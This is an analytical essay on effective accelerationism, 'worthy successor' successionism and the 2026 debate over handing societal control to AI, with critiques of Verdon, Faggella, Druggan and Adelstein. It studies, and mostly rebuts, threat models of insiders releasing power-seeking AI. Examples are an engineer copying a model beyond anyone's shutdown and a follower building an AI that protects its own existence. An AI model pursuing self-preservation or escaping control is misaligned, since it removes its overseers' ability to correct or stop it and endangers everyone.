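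Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in AI, does not welcome human replacement. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, lists Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints." 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* notes that he had also put "e/acc" in his Twitter name. He uses Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but reverses its meaning. Land's machine uses people until it can do without them, whereas Andreessen says of his version that "it serves us."

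The "murder" in 404 Media's title refers to Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and that these deaths are a form of murder. Delay can certainly kill, as when a regulator takes too long to approve a good drug. But if delaying a useful technology is murder, so is releasing a deadly one too early, which the manifesto doesn't discuss.

### What the physics shows

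Verdon and bayeslord base their case on the work of Jeremy England, an American physicist who studies how lifelike behaviour could arise in ordinary matter. England starts from a result by Gavin Crooks about why some changes are so hard to reverse. An egg that falls off a table breaks, and the pieces never jump back together. For a very small system that exchanges energy with its surroundings, Crooks showed that

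(probability of a change) / (probability of the same change in reverse) = e^σ,

where σ is the entropy that the change produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread into forms that can do no useful work. A change that produces no entropy is as likely to run backwards as forwards. If σ is 10, the forward change is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

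England applied this to matter that receives a steady supply of energy, such as molecules under a bright light. Sometimes the molecules fall into an arrangement that absorbs the light well. They then release the energy as heat, which makes the change hard to undo. Over time, these changes may accumulate and leave the matter in arrangements that are good at absorbing the energy around it. England calls this dissipative adaptation. He also worked out the minimum heat that anything must give off to copy itself. This minimum rises with the speed of the copying and the durability of the copies.

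In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord turn this into a law about the whole future. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy available to do work, and converts it to entropy. England's physics doesn't support so broad a claim. Crooks's equation compares a change with its reverse. It can't by itself predict which of two different changes will happen, because that also depends on how easily each one starts. A stick of dynamite would produce plenty of entropy by exploding, but it can lie in a shed for years without going off. Dissipative adaptation is also still a hypothesis, and physicists have explored it mostly in simulations of simple systems.

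Verdon and bayeslord extend their argument from physics to economics. They claim that living things copy themselves because more copies use more energy, and that intelligence helps living things find that energy. In their view, companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete in the same way, so capitalism is also a kind of intelligence, which directs energy to whatever makes civilisation grow. They argue that planners can't see enough of such a complicated system to control it, so people should have faith in the process and speed it up.

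The argument about planners doesn't depend on physics. The economist Friedrich Hayek made it long ago, and Andreessen cites him. It's a good argument against having officials set the price of bread, but a much weaker one against a rule about one dangerous product, because governments took lead out of petrol without having to understand the whole economy.

Effective accelerationists also appeal to a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They argue that regulation reduces variation and so slows adaptation. But natural selection works through the less fit dying out. A species can be better adapted after losing many of its members, but humanity can't benefit from its own extinction.

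The physicist Steve Hsu put a version of this objection to Verdon in a 2026 interview for his podcast Manifold. Hsu suggested that people who fear AI would welcome variety if they could remove the small chance of a terrible outcome. Verdon replied that great inventions come from the same unpredictable extremes, so nobody can remove the terrible outcomes without losing the inventions. That is sometimes true, but governments restrict smallpox to two laboratories, and this hasn't noticeably held back medicine.

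### Why a tendency isn't a reason

Even if the universe did tend towards civilisations that use ever more energy, that wouldn't make the outcome good. One reader replied to the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because, he explains, it is the will of the universe that her body return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. He could be right about the soil, and she would still want the treatment.

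Philosophers call the mistake the naturalistic fallacy. A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on an effective altruist forum, complains that instead of answering this objection, e/acc supporters say that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. This repeats Sutton's argument from inevitability, and it makes the movement hard to explain, because people wouldn't need to promote the outcome on Twitter if it were certain to happen anyway.

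Verdon told Hsu that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether a creature is likely to survive and pass on its genes or ideas. Trying to maximise pleasure, he argued, leads to slot machines and drugs. He would rather aim for persistence itself, and measure progress by how much free energy a civilisation captures, because physics can define that objectively. He compares critics who think this view shows too little concern for humans to the people who shouted at Galileo for saying the Earth was not at the centre.

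He is right that a life of drugged pleasure sounds like a poor goal, and many philosophers reject simple pleasure-maximising for that reason. But being able to measure something objectively doesn't make it worth having. We can measure weight very precisely, but that is no reason to make a civilisation as heavy as possible. Galileo discovered facts about where the planets are, and such facts can't establish whose suffering matters.

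Verdon's preferred measure is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. In Carl Sagan's version, a civilisation using P watts scores (log₁₀ P − 6)/10, so humanity, at about 20 trillion watts, scores about 0.73. A galaxy full of flourishing people would get the same score as a galaxy of automatic factories with nobody in it if both used the same power, so anyone who prefers the first must value something besides energy.

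### Whether e/acc is anti-human

The strongest support for the charge is in the *Notes*. Verdon and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life." They contrast this with transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and Verdon considers himself a post-humanist. They argue that intelligence will have to move into non-biological materials to reach the stars, so staying "perpetually anchored to the human form" would hold it back. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) concludes that if we take the idea of human-level AI seriously, e/acc aims to speed up human extinction.

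Unlike accelerationists who welcome human replacement, Andreessen wants at least 50 billion people, then many more on other planets. He counts depopulation among his enemies and insists that humans will always be the masters of technology. In a clip on The Last Invention, he says it is the forces opposed to technological progress that are "sort of anti human," because they want fewer people and lower living standards.

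| Who and when | The place of humans |
|---|---|
| Land, 1994 | An obstacle that capital will overcome |
| *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, 2022 | One form of intelligence, with no special claim to the future |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Masters of the machines, and far more numerous |
| Verdon on The Last Invention, 2025 | People with better doctors, cheaper education and more jobs |
| Verdon to Hsu, 2026 | One kind of being among hybrids and purely synthetic minds |

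One reply supporters give to the charge is that they don't expect AI to kill anybody. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* reports that Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from human-level AI at zero or close to it. That is a fair defence of his motives, since someone who builds something he believes to be safe isn't indifferent to the people it might harm, but his belief isn't evidence that AI is safe.

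A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, attributes supporters' confidence to a belief that markets align the interests of AIs and people. Markets do this surprisingly well for companies, which mostly have to please customers to survive, but they serve people who have something to sell. Andreessen thinks people always will, because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better than you at everything gains by trading with you. The principle doesn't guarantee that you can live on what you earn. Farmers could have found work for their horses after tractors arrived, but that work would have been worth less than the horses' feed. Critch and Tsimerman describe the same danger in a story where markets work perfectly and people starve because solar panels pay better than farmland.

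The same commenter reports that Verdon doesn't expect murderous AI because a world with less consciousness in it would be worth less. Free energy can't be the basis for that judgment. In the *Notes*, he and bayeslord dismiss the fear of unconscious "zombie" superintelligence by arguing that it would be at a disadvantage against conscious rivals. They give no evidence for this, and bacteria have thrived for billions of years, probably without consciousness. In 2026 Verdon told Hsu that suffering isn't objective from the standpoint of physics, which is an odd position for someone who relies on the value of conscious minds.

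Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* describes e/acc as a revival of the extropians, who discussed biotechnology, mind uploading and settling space on their mailing lists. Many extropians hoped to become the superior beings themselves, by living long enough to upgrade their bodies or move into computers. Verdon similarly told Hsu that he wants a symbiosis between people and machines and thinks AI could help us redesign our genes for longer lives and higher intelligence.

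But he also told Hsu that people who stay biological and unchanged will gradually become less fit and die out, that purely synthetic beings will exist too, and that he is "at peace with all these paths." He doesn't want humans harmed, but he doesn't think much is lost if the eventual winners aren't human. That is enough to alarm anyone who wants their descendants to be human. Andreessen's version of e/acc doesn't share this attitude, and it would be unfair to hold it against everyone who puts the label in a profile.

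### From wanting speed to releasing a rogue AI

Hendrycks and colleagues named ideological commitment to acceleration as one reason someone might release a dangerous AI. For the ideology to lead to such a release, a person who wants fast AI would have to stop minding whether it replaces humanity, then come to want it to, and then act on that wish.

People can want faster technological progress without accepting human replacement. Andreessen wants more people, and Williams wants better lives for workers. The investor Reid Hoffman told The Last Invention that he looks forward to a free doctor in every pocket, and he doesn't like to be called an accelerationist. Verdon does accept replacement, at least of humans as they are now. His physics makes replacement easier for others to accept, because under it people are valuable only as one means of capturing energy. It is unclear how many followers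 have taken that part seriously. Some probably just like building things and dislike being told not to.

The evidence that accepting replacement leads people to want it is weaker. *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) claims that accelerationists see superhuman AIs as our rightful heirs. It quotes Verdon on the human form, as well as Sutton and Page, whom it counts as accelerationists although neither helped found e/acc. Most of these remarks express acceptance, but Page's, which is reported second-hand, expresses something stronger. Hsu goes further than Verdon did in the interview and expresses a preference for humans to lose power, though not a wish for them to die. He often says that if an ape-like creature is still running things in the far future, something will have gone very badly wrong.

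*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes a more disturbing report from Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many people working in AI who believe "it would be good to wipe out people." If he is right, some people in the industry do want humans replaced. But Lanier doesn't name them, and his remark doesn't connect them with e/acc. They may have reached this view some other way, or they may have been trying to shock him.

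No e/acc supporter is publicly known to have tried to build an AI to harm people. *Suicidal Compassion* gives no example, though one would have helped its argument. ChaosGPT's maker is anonymous, so his beliefs are unknown. But the movement is only four years old, and for most of that time no publicly available AI could have done much damage by itself, so the lack of known attempts is weak evidence of what someone might do with a more capable one.

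The ideology itself is more reassuring than the record because it gives its followers plenty of lawful things to do. When Hsu asked what he would advise a frightened young man with a technical education to do, Verdon suggested a rocket company, an AI laboratory, biotechnology or more study of biophysics. A follower who expects machines to win through competition has no need to attack anyone, and an attack would bring on the controls that e/acc opposes. Aum Shinrikyo's doctrine, by contrast, eventually required its members to start the catastrophe themselves.

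If one person in ten took each of the three steps, one in a thousand of those who want fast AI would act. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but it illustrates why a popular ideology can contain a dangerous idea and still produce very few dangerous people, though the earlier calculation showed that very few might be enough.

A follower of Verdon could build a power-seeking AI on purpose without wanting it to replace humans. Verdon told Hsu that besides aligning machines with people, he is interested in aligning human culture with the "persistence of machines." He thinks present AIs have little interest in surviving, but if that changes, he expects people who want to unplug them to provoke an unnecessary war. A follower might try to prevent that war by building an AI that protects its own existence, giving it money, and promising never to turn it off, in the hope of befriending it. Verdon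 hasn't proposed this, but it follows more naturally from what he says than a plan to kill people does.

### Opposing safeguards

There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that e/acc's supporters may make a dangerous AI easier for other people to get, whatever they would do with one themselves. Andreessen describes a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation against technology and life, conducted under names that include "existential risk," "trust and safety," "tech ethics" and "risk management." At AI companies, departments with roughly these names stop chatbots from helping people build car bombs.

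Verdon wants to spread advanced AI as widely as possible, mainly through open source. His main fear is that one company or country will get far ahead and dominate everyone else. He argued to Hsu that a central authority attracts people who want power, and that whoever captures it gets everything. Stopping AI everywhere would take a world government that watched every computer, and he said he would rather die than let that happen.

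The danger he describes is real. A government with sole control of a superintelligence could be very hard to remove, and safety is a convenient excuse for a company that wants to keep competitors out. But most safeguards are far more limited than a world government. OpenAI, for example, could have stopped ChaosGPT by closing an account. Wide access also helps people who want to do harm. Someone like Bartkus, who shared none of e/acc's optimism, would have benefited from every safeguard its supporters managed to remove. Those supporters would be increasing the number of people with access, which raises the chance, calculated earlier, that somebody causes a catastrophe, even if none of them wanted one.

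Verdon also thinks that worrying about disaster helps cause it, which he calls "hyperstition," a word that Land's circle used in the 1990s. People who study dangerous viruses may leak one, and people who train AI for cybersecurity may end up with a weapon. The break-ins of July 2026 give him some support, since they happened during security tests. But the models got in because they were good at programming, and companies would have developed that skill even if nobody had worried.

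The movement's political influence is difficult to measure, but e/acc probably did more to make opposition to AI safeguards fashionable than to create it. The host of The Last Invention said in 2025 that President Trump and Vice President Vance had both embraced some of Verdon's ideas. In 2026 Verdon called himself aligned with the administration and praised its deregulation of AI. Andreessen's firm campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. But large AI companies and several members of Congress also opposed the bill, and politicians who want economic growth and fear China have reasons to oppose safeguards without e/acc's arguments from thermodynamics.

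By 2026 Verdon spoke as if he had largely got what he wanted. He told Hsu that when he arrived in the Bay Area, more than three years earlier, every AI laboratory had been preoccupied with doom. He was glad there was now more balance, and credited Musk with preaching "straight up e/acc gospel" in his plans for computing in space. The interview took place at a Berkeley conference full of people who fear AI, and Verdon said he had come to look for a synthesis with them. He was also working with colleagues of the neuroscientist Karl Friston to turn his ideas into academic papers.

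### Buterin's defensive version

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had already proposed a synthesis in *My Techno-Optimism*, published a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees that technology has mostly been very good for people and that delaying it does harm. He makes an exception for superintelligent AI, because a mistake with it could leave no survivors to learn from it. He calls his alternative d/acc, where the *d* stands chiefly for "defensive," but also for "decentralized," "democratic" and "differential."

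Buterin argues that people can choose which technologies to speed up. Some make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, air filters that remove germs, and software without security holes. If these came first, a society could survive a few murderous members without a government that watches everyone. In the earlier calculation, d/acc would lower each attacker's chance of success, so it would help even if nobody could reduce the number of attackers or restrict their access.

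Buterin's strategy of favouring defensive technology is harder to apply to AI than to germs. An air filter is no use to a terrorist, but a model that finds security holes will help whoever runs it, and the defender has to fix every hole while an attacker needs only one. Buterin partly conceded this in January 2025, when he suggested a way to restrict AI in an emergency if defences weren't ready in time. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies, which could withhold it to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Approval would cover every machine or none, so no government could switch off its rivals' machines and keep its own running. Verdon's objection to central control still applies, because somebody has to control the approvals. But that person could only stop everyone at once, a power much less useful to a would-be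 dictator than the world government Verdon fears.

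## The Worthy Successor meetings and a departure from xAI

Dan Faggella, who runs the AI market research company Emerj, wants intelligence to grow far beyond ours, as Verdon does, but he is much choosier about what should follow us. He calls an AI a "worthy successor" if it is so good that we should want it to take charge of the future. He has written that such an AI would surpass all of humanity in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and therefore in moral value. He has built a podcast series around the idea and brought people from leading AI companies together to discuss it.

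### What would make a successor worthy

Faggella explained his reasoning in *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI*, a May 2024 Future of Life Institute interview about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly everything people can. He takes two terms from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. *Conatus* is the drive of every living thing to keep existing, and *potentia* is everything it can use to do so. Shells, eyesight, flight, language and computers are all potentia. The earliest life had none of these, and Faggella thinks most potentia has yet to appear.

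He draws two arguments from this, the first about what is good. People can value romantic love, painting or service to a community only because evolution gave them minds capable of such things, unlike a sea snail's. Minds far beyond ours could presumably discover goods that we can't imagine, and Faggella doubts that anyone could seriously claim we have already found the best ones.

The other argument is that an asteroid, the sun's eventual expansion or a hostile alien species could end life on Earth, and a more capable being would have a better chance of keeping what he calls the torch of life alight.

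The first argument leaves out the evils that potentia makes possible. A sea snail can neither write a love poem nor run a torture chamber. Greater minds could discover new evils as well as new goods, so moral value doesn't follow from capability in the way Faggella's definition suggests. The second argument is sound over very long periods but gives us little reason to hurry. The sun will last for billions of years, and Faggella himself talks about outcomes a thousand or two million years away.

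Faggella says his standard for worthiness is deliberately subjective and that other people may set their own. He strongly prefers a conscious successor, and he wants one that keeps developing in new directions instead of pursuing a single narrow goal. He describes an unworthy successor as an unconscious AI that consumes stars and captures energy over and over. Such an AI would rank very high on the Kardashev scale, the measure Verdon prefers.

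He also lists things an AI could do that would persuade him. It could explain ideas that no human would ever have discovered, in terms he could follow. It could tell him its goals and give him small samples of its experience through a device connected to his brain. It could also make whatever he asked for appear, from a spaceship to a plate of tuna tartare, with technology as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a lemur's. He would probably tell an AI to "take the keys" if it did all that.

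These are poor tests of whether an AI deserves power. Making a spaceship appear would prove only that it was powerful. An AI that wanted control would have reason to make its goals sound heartening, and one that could act directly on Faggella's brain might give him a blissful experience without feeling anything itself. He recognises part of the problem. When the interviewer suggested that a successor might leave a tenth of the galaxy to humans, Faggella agreed that its promised treatment of us could be another test, but he didn't know how far he could trust the promise.

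Faggella would hand over power to a successor, though he doubts that we would do well under it. "I think our attenuation is imminent, but I don't think it should be horrible," he said, and he hopes a successor would treat people well. Musk, by contrast, looks for reasons why a superintelligence would keep us.

### Wanting a successor without wanting it now

The interviewer asked whether this meant we should race to build superintelligence. "Not at all," Faggella said. He doesn't want to destroy what people value today for the sake of something hypothetical, and he described himself as more or less a humanist day to day. He rejected the idea of taking the first strong AI that comes along, making it as powerful as possible and hoping for the best.

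He sorts people's views on a grid, which he presented at a 2024 conference in Panama City that the hosts of the London Futurists podcast attended. One side of the grid is the future a person wants:

- **Preservation.** Nothing should go beyond humanity as it is now.
- **Progression.** People may enhance themselves and build strong AI, as long as it serves human purposes.
- **Ascension.** Intelligence should rise as far above us as we are above sea snails.

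The other side is how to govern the journey, from strict control through cooperation to complete freedom. Someone can therefore want AI to surpass humanity and still want tight regulation of how it does so, though e/acc's supporters usually want both ascension and freedom. Faggella suspects that self-interest explains much of this. Trailing companies want few rules because rules would protect the leader, while a leader like Sam Altman of OpenAI can be friendlier to regulators.

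Faggella's main complaint about regulation is that officials at bodies such as the United Nations, where he has spoken, assume everyone wants a world of happy humans served by machines. He would like them to ask openly what kind of future people want, since a hidden disagreement could turn into a conflict. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series on governing advanced AI whose guests include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who warns about uncontrollable AI.

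Faggella predicts human replacement and prefers it on certain conditions, but he promotes discussion of it more than replacement itself. His conditions give him a reason to oppose the release of any power-seeking AI that exists today. They would be less of a safeguard with an impatient follower. If worthiness is subjective, an engineer who had spent months talking to an impressive model could decide that it was worthy and that letting it out was a moral duty.

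### San Francisco and New York

In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind" at a mansion in San Francisco. Torres cites it as evidence that the wish for AI to replace us has become popular in Silicon Valley, and points to Faggella's report that founders of AI companies attended.

Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) is the fullest published account of one of these gatherings. She attended an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She reports that the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape the American government's AI policy.

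Faggella told them they could tie their moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions." He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have kinds of bliss we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly.

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress and Under Secretary of the Army, spoke against this. "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" he said, and he insisted that a future in which AI is only a tool was still possible. Faggella called him brave and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you." He later interviewed Carson for his podcast, in a series on US-China relations.

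Carson's answer is stronger than it may have sounded to that audience. Successionists often ask what right we would have to hold back a conscious being greater than ourselves. People who build only tools don't have to answer this, because they don't create such a being. In practice, though, nobody can reliably tell whether an advanced AI is still only a tool.

Afterwards a couple of dozen people went for drinks on a hotel balcony, where Samuel found that they disagreed about what they wanted. Some called themselves transhumanists and hoped to keep some version of humanity going. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI. He would have AI work out how to do it and then "take it off the leash" to direct its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of humans to make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because companies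 had trained AI on human writing and the human spirit would live on in it.

That is a strange consolation. A woman's letters may preserve much of her spirit, but keeping them wouldn't make her children content to lose her. Learning from human writing is also a low standard for a successor, and Faggella's own criteria would reject it, because an unconscious program can meet it. The researcher was accepting extinction, at least in conversation, and Samuel doesn't say that he was working towards it. The biologist proposed something more dangerous, because nobody would control an AI off its leash, whatever he hoped it would do for the select few.

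Samuel writes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. People from three leading AI companies attended the meeting, which supports her claim to some extent, but they came as individuals, some perhaps out of curiosity, and an invitation-only meeting tends to attract people who like its theme. Faggella's remark to Carson implies that the view is rare elsewhere. Some of Samuel's other evidence concerns e/acc, such as Andreessen's praise for its founders and Altman's joke to Verdon that "you cannot outaccelerate me." Andreessen wants many more humans, so his support for e/acc is weak evidence that many people want humans replaced.

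Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, has similar reach and similar disagreement among its guests. By late 2026 its "Worthy Successor" series had 26 episodes, with guests such as the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Martin Rees, the British cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, discussed his belief that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new, designed form of intelligence. His condition is in the episode's title, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside." Joseph Carlsmith argued instead that the successor should be a wiser civilisation helped by AI, so appearing on the series does not mean that a guest wants humans to disappear.

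### Michael Druggan's posts

Michael Druggan worked at Musk's AI company, xAI, and described himself as part of the "worthy successor" movement. In July 2025 he announced on X (formerly Twitter) that he was no longer at the company because of "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy."

TechIssuesToday, a small technology news site, collected the posts. In one exchange about AI and human survival, another user wrote that they would prefer their child to live. Druggan replied, "Selfish tbh" (to be honest), and later deleted the reply. In a longer post, he imagined a future AI with 10^100 times the moral significance of a human. He wrote that standing in its way would be "extremely selfish" of him, even if it endangered him or those he loved most.

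"Selfish" is the wrong word for the parent, who was putting a child first and might well have died for that child. At most the parent was partial, like a man who pulls his own daughter from the river first.

The argument about the AI relies on an enormous number that nothing supports. Suppose the chance that a particular AI would matter that much were only one in 10^80, which is like picking one atom at random from the observable universe and getting the right one. Multiplying the chance by the significance gives

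10^100 × 10^−80 = 10^20,

so the AI would still count for as much as 100 billion billion people, more than ten billion times the world's population. Anyone who reasons this way could justify sacrificing everybody on practically no evidence, simply by imagining a large enough number. Most people would conclude that something is wrong with the method.

In his defence, Druggan wrote on 19 July that "no one in the 'worthy successor' movement is anti-human," and said that moral significance doesn't depend on having human DNA. He added, "We don't want bad things to happen to humans for no reason." The qualifier "for no reason" weakens the reassurance, because his critics worried that he would consider a superior AI a good enough reason. According to TechIssuesToday, he also said he didn't want extinction but thought superintelligence was worth the risk.

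It isn't clear whether Druggan was fired or resigned. TechIssuesToday says that xAI fired him, but the words it quotes from him would also fit a resignation under pressure. It has no statement from Musk or xAI about the reason. Musk may have objected to the philosophy, which resembles the view he says he quarrelled with Page about. The company may also have disliked the publicity. In February 2025 another engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, resigned after xAI told him to delete a post or lose his job, though the post had only ranked an unreleased model against its competitors. Several people pointed out that Musk had promised in 2023 to pay the legal bills of anyone whose employer treated them unfairly over a post on the network. Nothing in the coverage suggests that Druggan had acted on his beliefs at work.

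The AI Frontiers essay treats Druggan as an accelerationist, but his argument about how much an AI's life would be worth is much closer to the utilitarian reasoning that the essay considers more common and more dangerous. The essay infers from his case that AI companies may cut ties with employees who voice such views, and that others will therefore keep quiet.

If so, the companies may be making themselves a little less safe. When an engineer argues in public for taking risks with human survival, colleagues can argue back and managers have a reason to think about what he has access to. Both benefits are lost if he learns to say nothing. An employer can reasonably refuse to let such a person guard a dangerous model, but a rule against talking about the subject doesn't achieve that. Druggan's departure didn't keep everyone from xAI away from the subject either, since Samuel met people from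 the company at the New York symposium two months later.

### Thiel's hesitation and the wish to become posthuman

In October 2026 Torres objected to the word "successionism" and to journalists who use it, including Samuel. Torres thinks the word draws attention to people who want separate AIs to replace us, and away from a larger group who want to become the replacements. Many in this larger group dislike successionism. They want an obedient superintelligence that will help them merge with machines or live as software.

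Torres describes two steps. The first is creating or becoming a new posthuman species, and the second is letting it replace humanity. People who want only the first hold what Torres calls the "coexistence view," and those who want both hold the "replacement view." Torres considers coexistence totally implausible. Torres names Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as people who want a posthuman future but aren't successionists. Altman has argued that we must merge with machines to survive, and Amodei has written that digital copies of human minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations." Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

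In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked the billionaire investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh," and Douthat remarked that he was hesitating. Thiel said he didn't know, began two sentences with "I would" without finishing either, and then said, "There's so many questions implicit in this." When Douthat asked directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes.

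According to Torres's earlier account of the interview, Thiel then said he wanted technology to transform people radically and make them immortal. He thought changing one's clothes or sex organs was too little, and that people should be able to transform their hearts, minds and entire bodies. But when the conversation turned to copying minds into computers, he said "I'd rather have my body" and that he didn't want "just a computer program that simulates me."

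Thiel may have paused because the question is hard for someone who hopes that humans will become immortal and very different from what they are now. It isn't obvious whether the human race would then have endured. The pause could also mean that he didn't care whether humanity survived, since most people would have answered faster, but the rest of his answer fits the first explanation better.

It also shows why transforming people differs from replacing them. If a doctor gave a woman a new heart, then better eyesight, and eventually another two hundred years of life, she would still be there to enjoy them, but she wouldn't be if the doctor killed her and raised a healthier woman in her place. Samuel points out that humans have always been changing, and that our ancestors' jaws changed shape when they took up farming. She therefore finds it too simple to ask people only to remain human, as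 Pope Leo did in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. Replacement is terrible because people die without having agreed to it, and gradual change doesn't require such deaths.

Torres has a good reply about uploading. A computer could run two copies of the same mind, one in France and one in China, and Torres argues that a single person can't be both. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci has called uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. If he is right, uploading everyone would replace everyone, even if they all volunteered expecting to wake up inside the machine. Thiel's preference for his body avoids this problem, but others on Torres's list might not.

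People who stay as they are would face a different danger. Torres asks why posthumans would keep us once we were useless and in the way. One reason is that they would once have been human themselves, with unenhanced parents and friends, unlike a separately built AI. People also look after many relatives who are of no economic use to them. But that affection might not last for centuries, and the biologist in New York already expected most people to be left behind. Someone who forecasts that outcome and carries on anyway bears some responsibility for it, even if they don't want it.

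The broad category is also less useful for identifying who might release a power-seeking AI on purpose. People who want to live forever need an AI that will do as they ask, and a rogue one could kill them and everyone else. Going by what Thiel says he wants, he would have more to lose from a rogue AI than most of us. Druggan wrote that it would be selfish to stop a great enough AI even if it threatened him, so his argument rules out self-preservation as a reason to hold back.

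## The 2026 dispute over handing control to AI

Druggan used an invented number, but the idea behind his argument is old. Utilitarians think the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and they count everyone's wellbeing equally. If AIs could be conscious and far happier than people, the theory seems to favour giving them the world. In 2026 this idea became part of a public argument about handover, which means giving AI the final say over society while humans live on. By late November the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had joined the argument.

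### How a kind person might release a dangerous AI

An engineer at an AI company might be convinced that its newest model is conscious, wise and kinder than any politician. If voters decided that humans must stay in charge of AI, she might think this would condemn billions of future AIs to servitude, and copy the model to computers where nobody could turn it off. The *Suicidal Compassion* essay in AI Frontiers describes a similar case. Utilitarians might see such a vote as "lock-in," meaning that it permanently fixes today's values, and be tempted to release AIs capable of taking control.

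The engineer would be horrified by a massacre and hopes that people will do well under the AI. She is still a deliberate builder if she knows that the model will fight to keep its power, even if she expects it to use that power well. Unlike someone who wants mass death, she might change her mind if a colleague showed her that the model was lying or wasn't conscious. But she may be harder to stop, because she has a legitimate reason to be near the model and her colleagues trust her.

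A utilitarian calculation could make a reckless release look like a duty. Suppose she gives a good future under human control a value of 1, a future full of flourishing AIs a value of V, and a failed release a value of zero. If the release has a chance p of going well, its expected value is pV, which exceeds 1 whenever

p > 1/V.

If V is 1,000, she should release the model even if she thinks there is a 99.8 percent chance of losing everything.

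This calculation leaves out the possibility of waiting. People who keep control can still create happy AIs later, once they know how to do it safely, so the future under human control may be worth much more than 1. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years if it lowered the risk of an existential catastrophe by a single percentage point. The engineer's case for acting now therefore depends on her belief that the voters' decision is permanent, even though most decisions by voters can be reversed later.

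### Super-beneficiaries and their 99.99 percent

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gets so much more pleasure from resources than people do that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. In their 2021 paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such a being a "super-beneficiary." A digital mind might be one because it needs few resources to live, thinks so fast that it fits years of experience into a day, or makes many copies of itself.

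The AI Frontiers essay objects that the name "super-beneficiary" makes the utility monster more palatable. It quotes Shulman and Bostrom's statement that total wellbeing would eventually be much greater if super-beneficiaries populated the world "rather than life as we know it." That statement follows almost from the definition of a super-beneficiary, and it isn't a recommendation to create such a world. Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

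They compare three ways to divide the world's future resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. A utilitarian who accepted the third option would give up only about one part in ten thousand of the best possible result. Humans might not lose much either, because advanced technology could make the total enormous. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and 0.01 percent of that is nearly two billion times the power humanity uses today.

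Shulman and Bostrom think it would be attractive to make the split more likely and both extremes less likely, partly as a hedge in case either side's morality is mistaken. So they endorse a future in which digital minds, if they exist, have most of the resources, but not one without people.

The essay calls the human share a "terrarium." The word understates the share's size, but it is fair about how insecure the share would be. A country whose neighbour was ten thousand times richer would keep its territory only as long as the neighbour let it. The essay also predicts that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. A strict utilitarian might, but people who recommend a compromise because they are unsure of utilitarianism are not strict utilitarians.

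### The case for handover

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) is the fullest recent defence of handover. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of the philosophy writer Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought published it in June as a personal guest post.

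Adelstein wants AIs to eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He argues that evolution made people only moderately virtuous, whereas developers can aim for virtue when they build an AI. He also expects AIs to be much more intelligent than people and quick enough to handle crises that unfold faster than people can think. He wants them to reflect on morality and change their values when they find good reasons, because every past society made terrible moral mistakes and ours probably makes some too.

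He compares three futures. In the best, AIs find the correct moral values and follow them. In the second, AIs follow a compromise among reasonable views, and he guesses this would be worth less than a tenth as much. In the third, nobody directs the future according to any particular set of values, and he guesses this would be worth less than a tenth of the second. He expects the third if humans stay in charge, so by his guesses a human-run future would be worth less than 1 percent of the best one. Much of the urgency depends on these guesses, because if a human-run future would be half as good as the best one, there would be far less to gain from giving up control.

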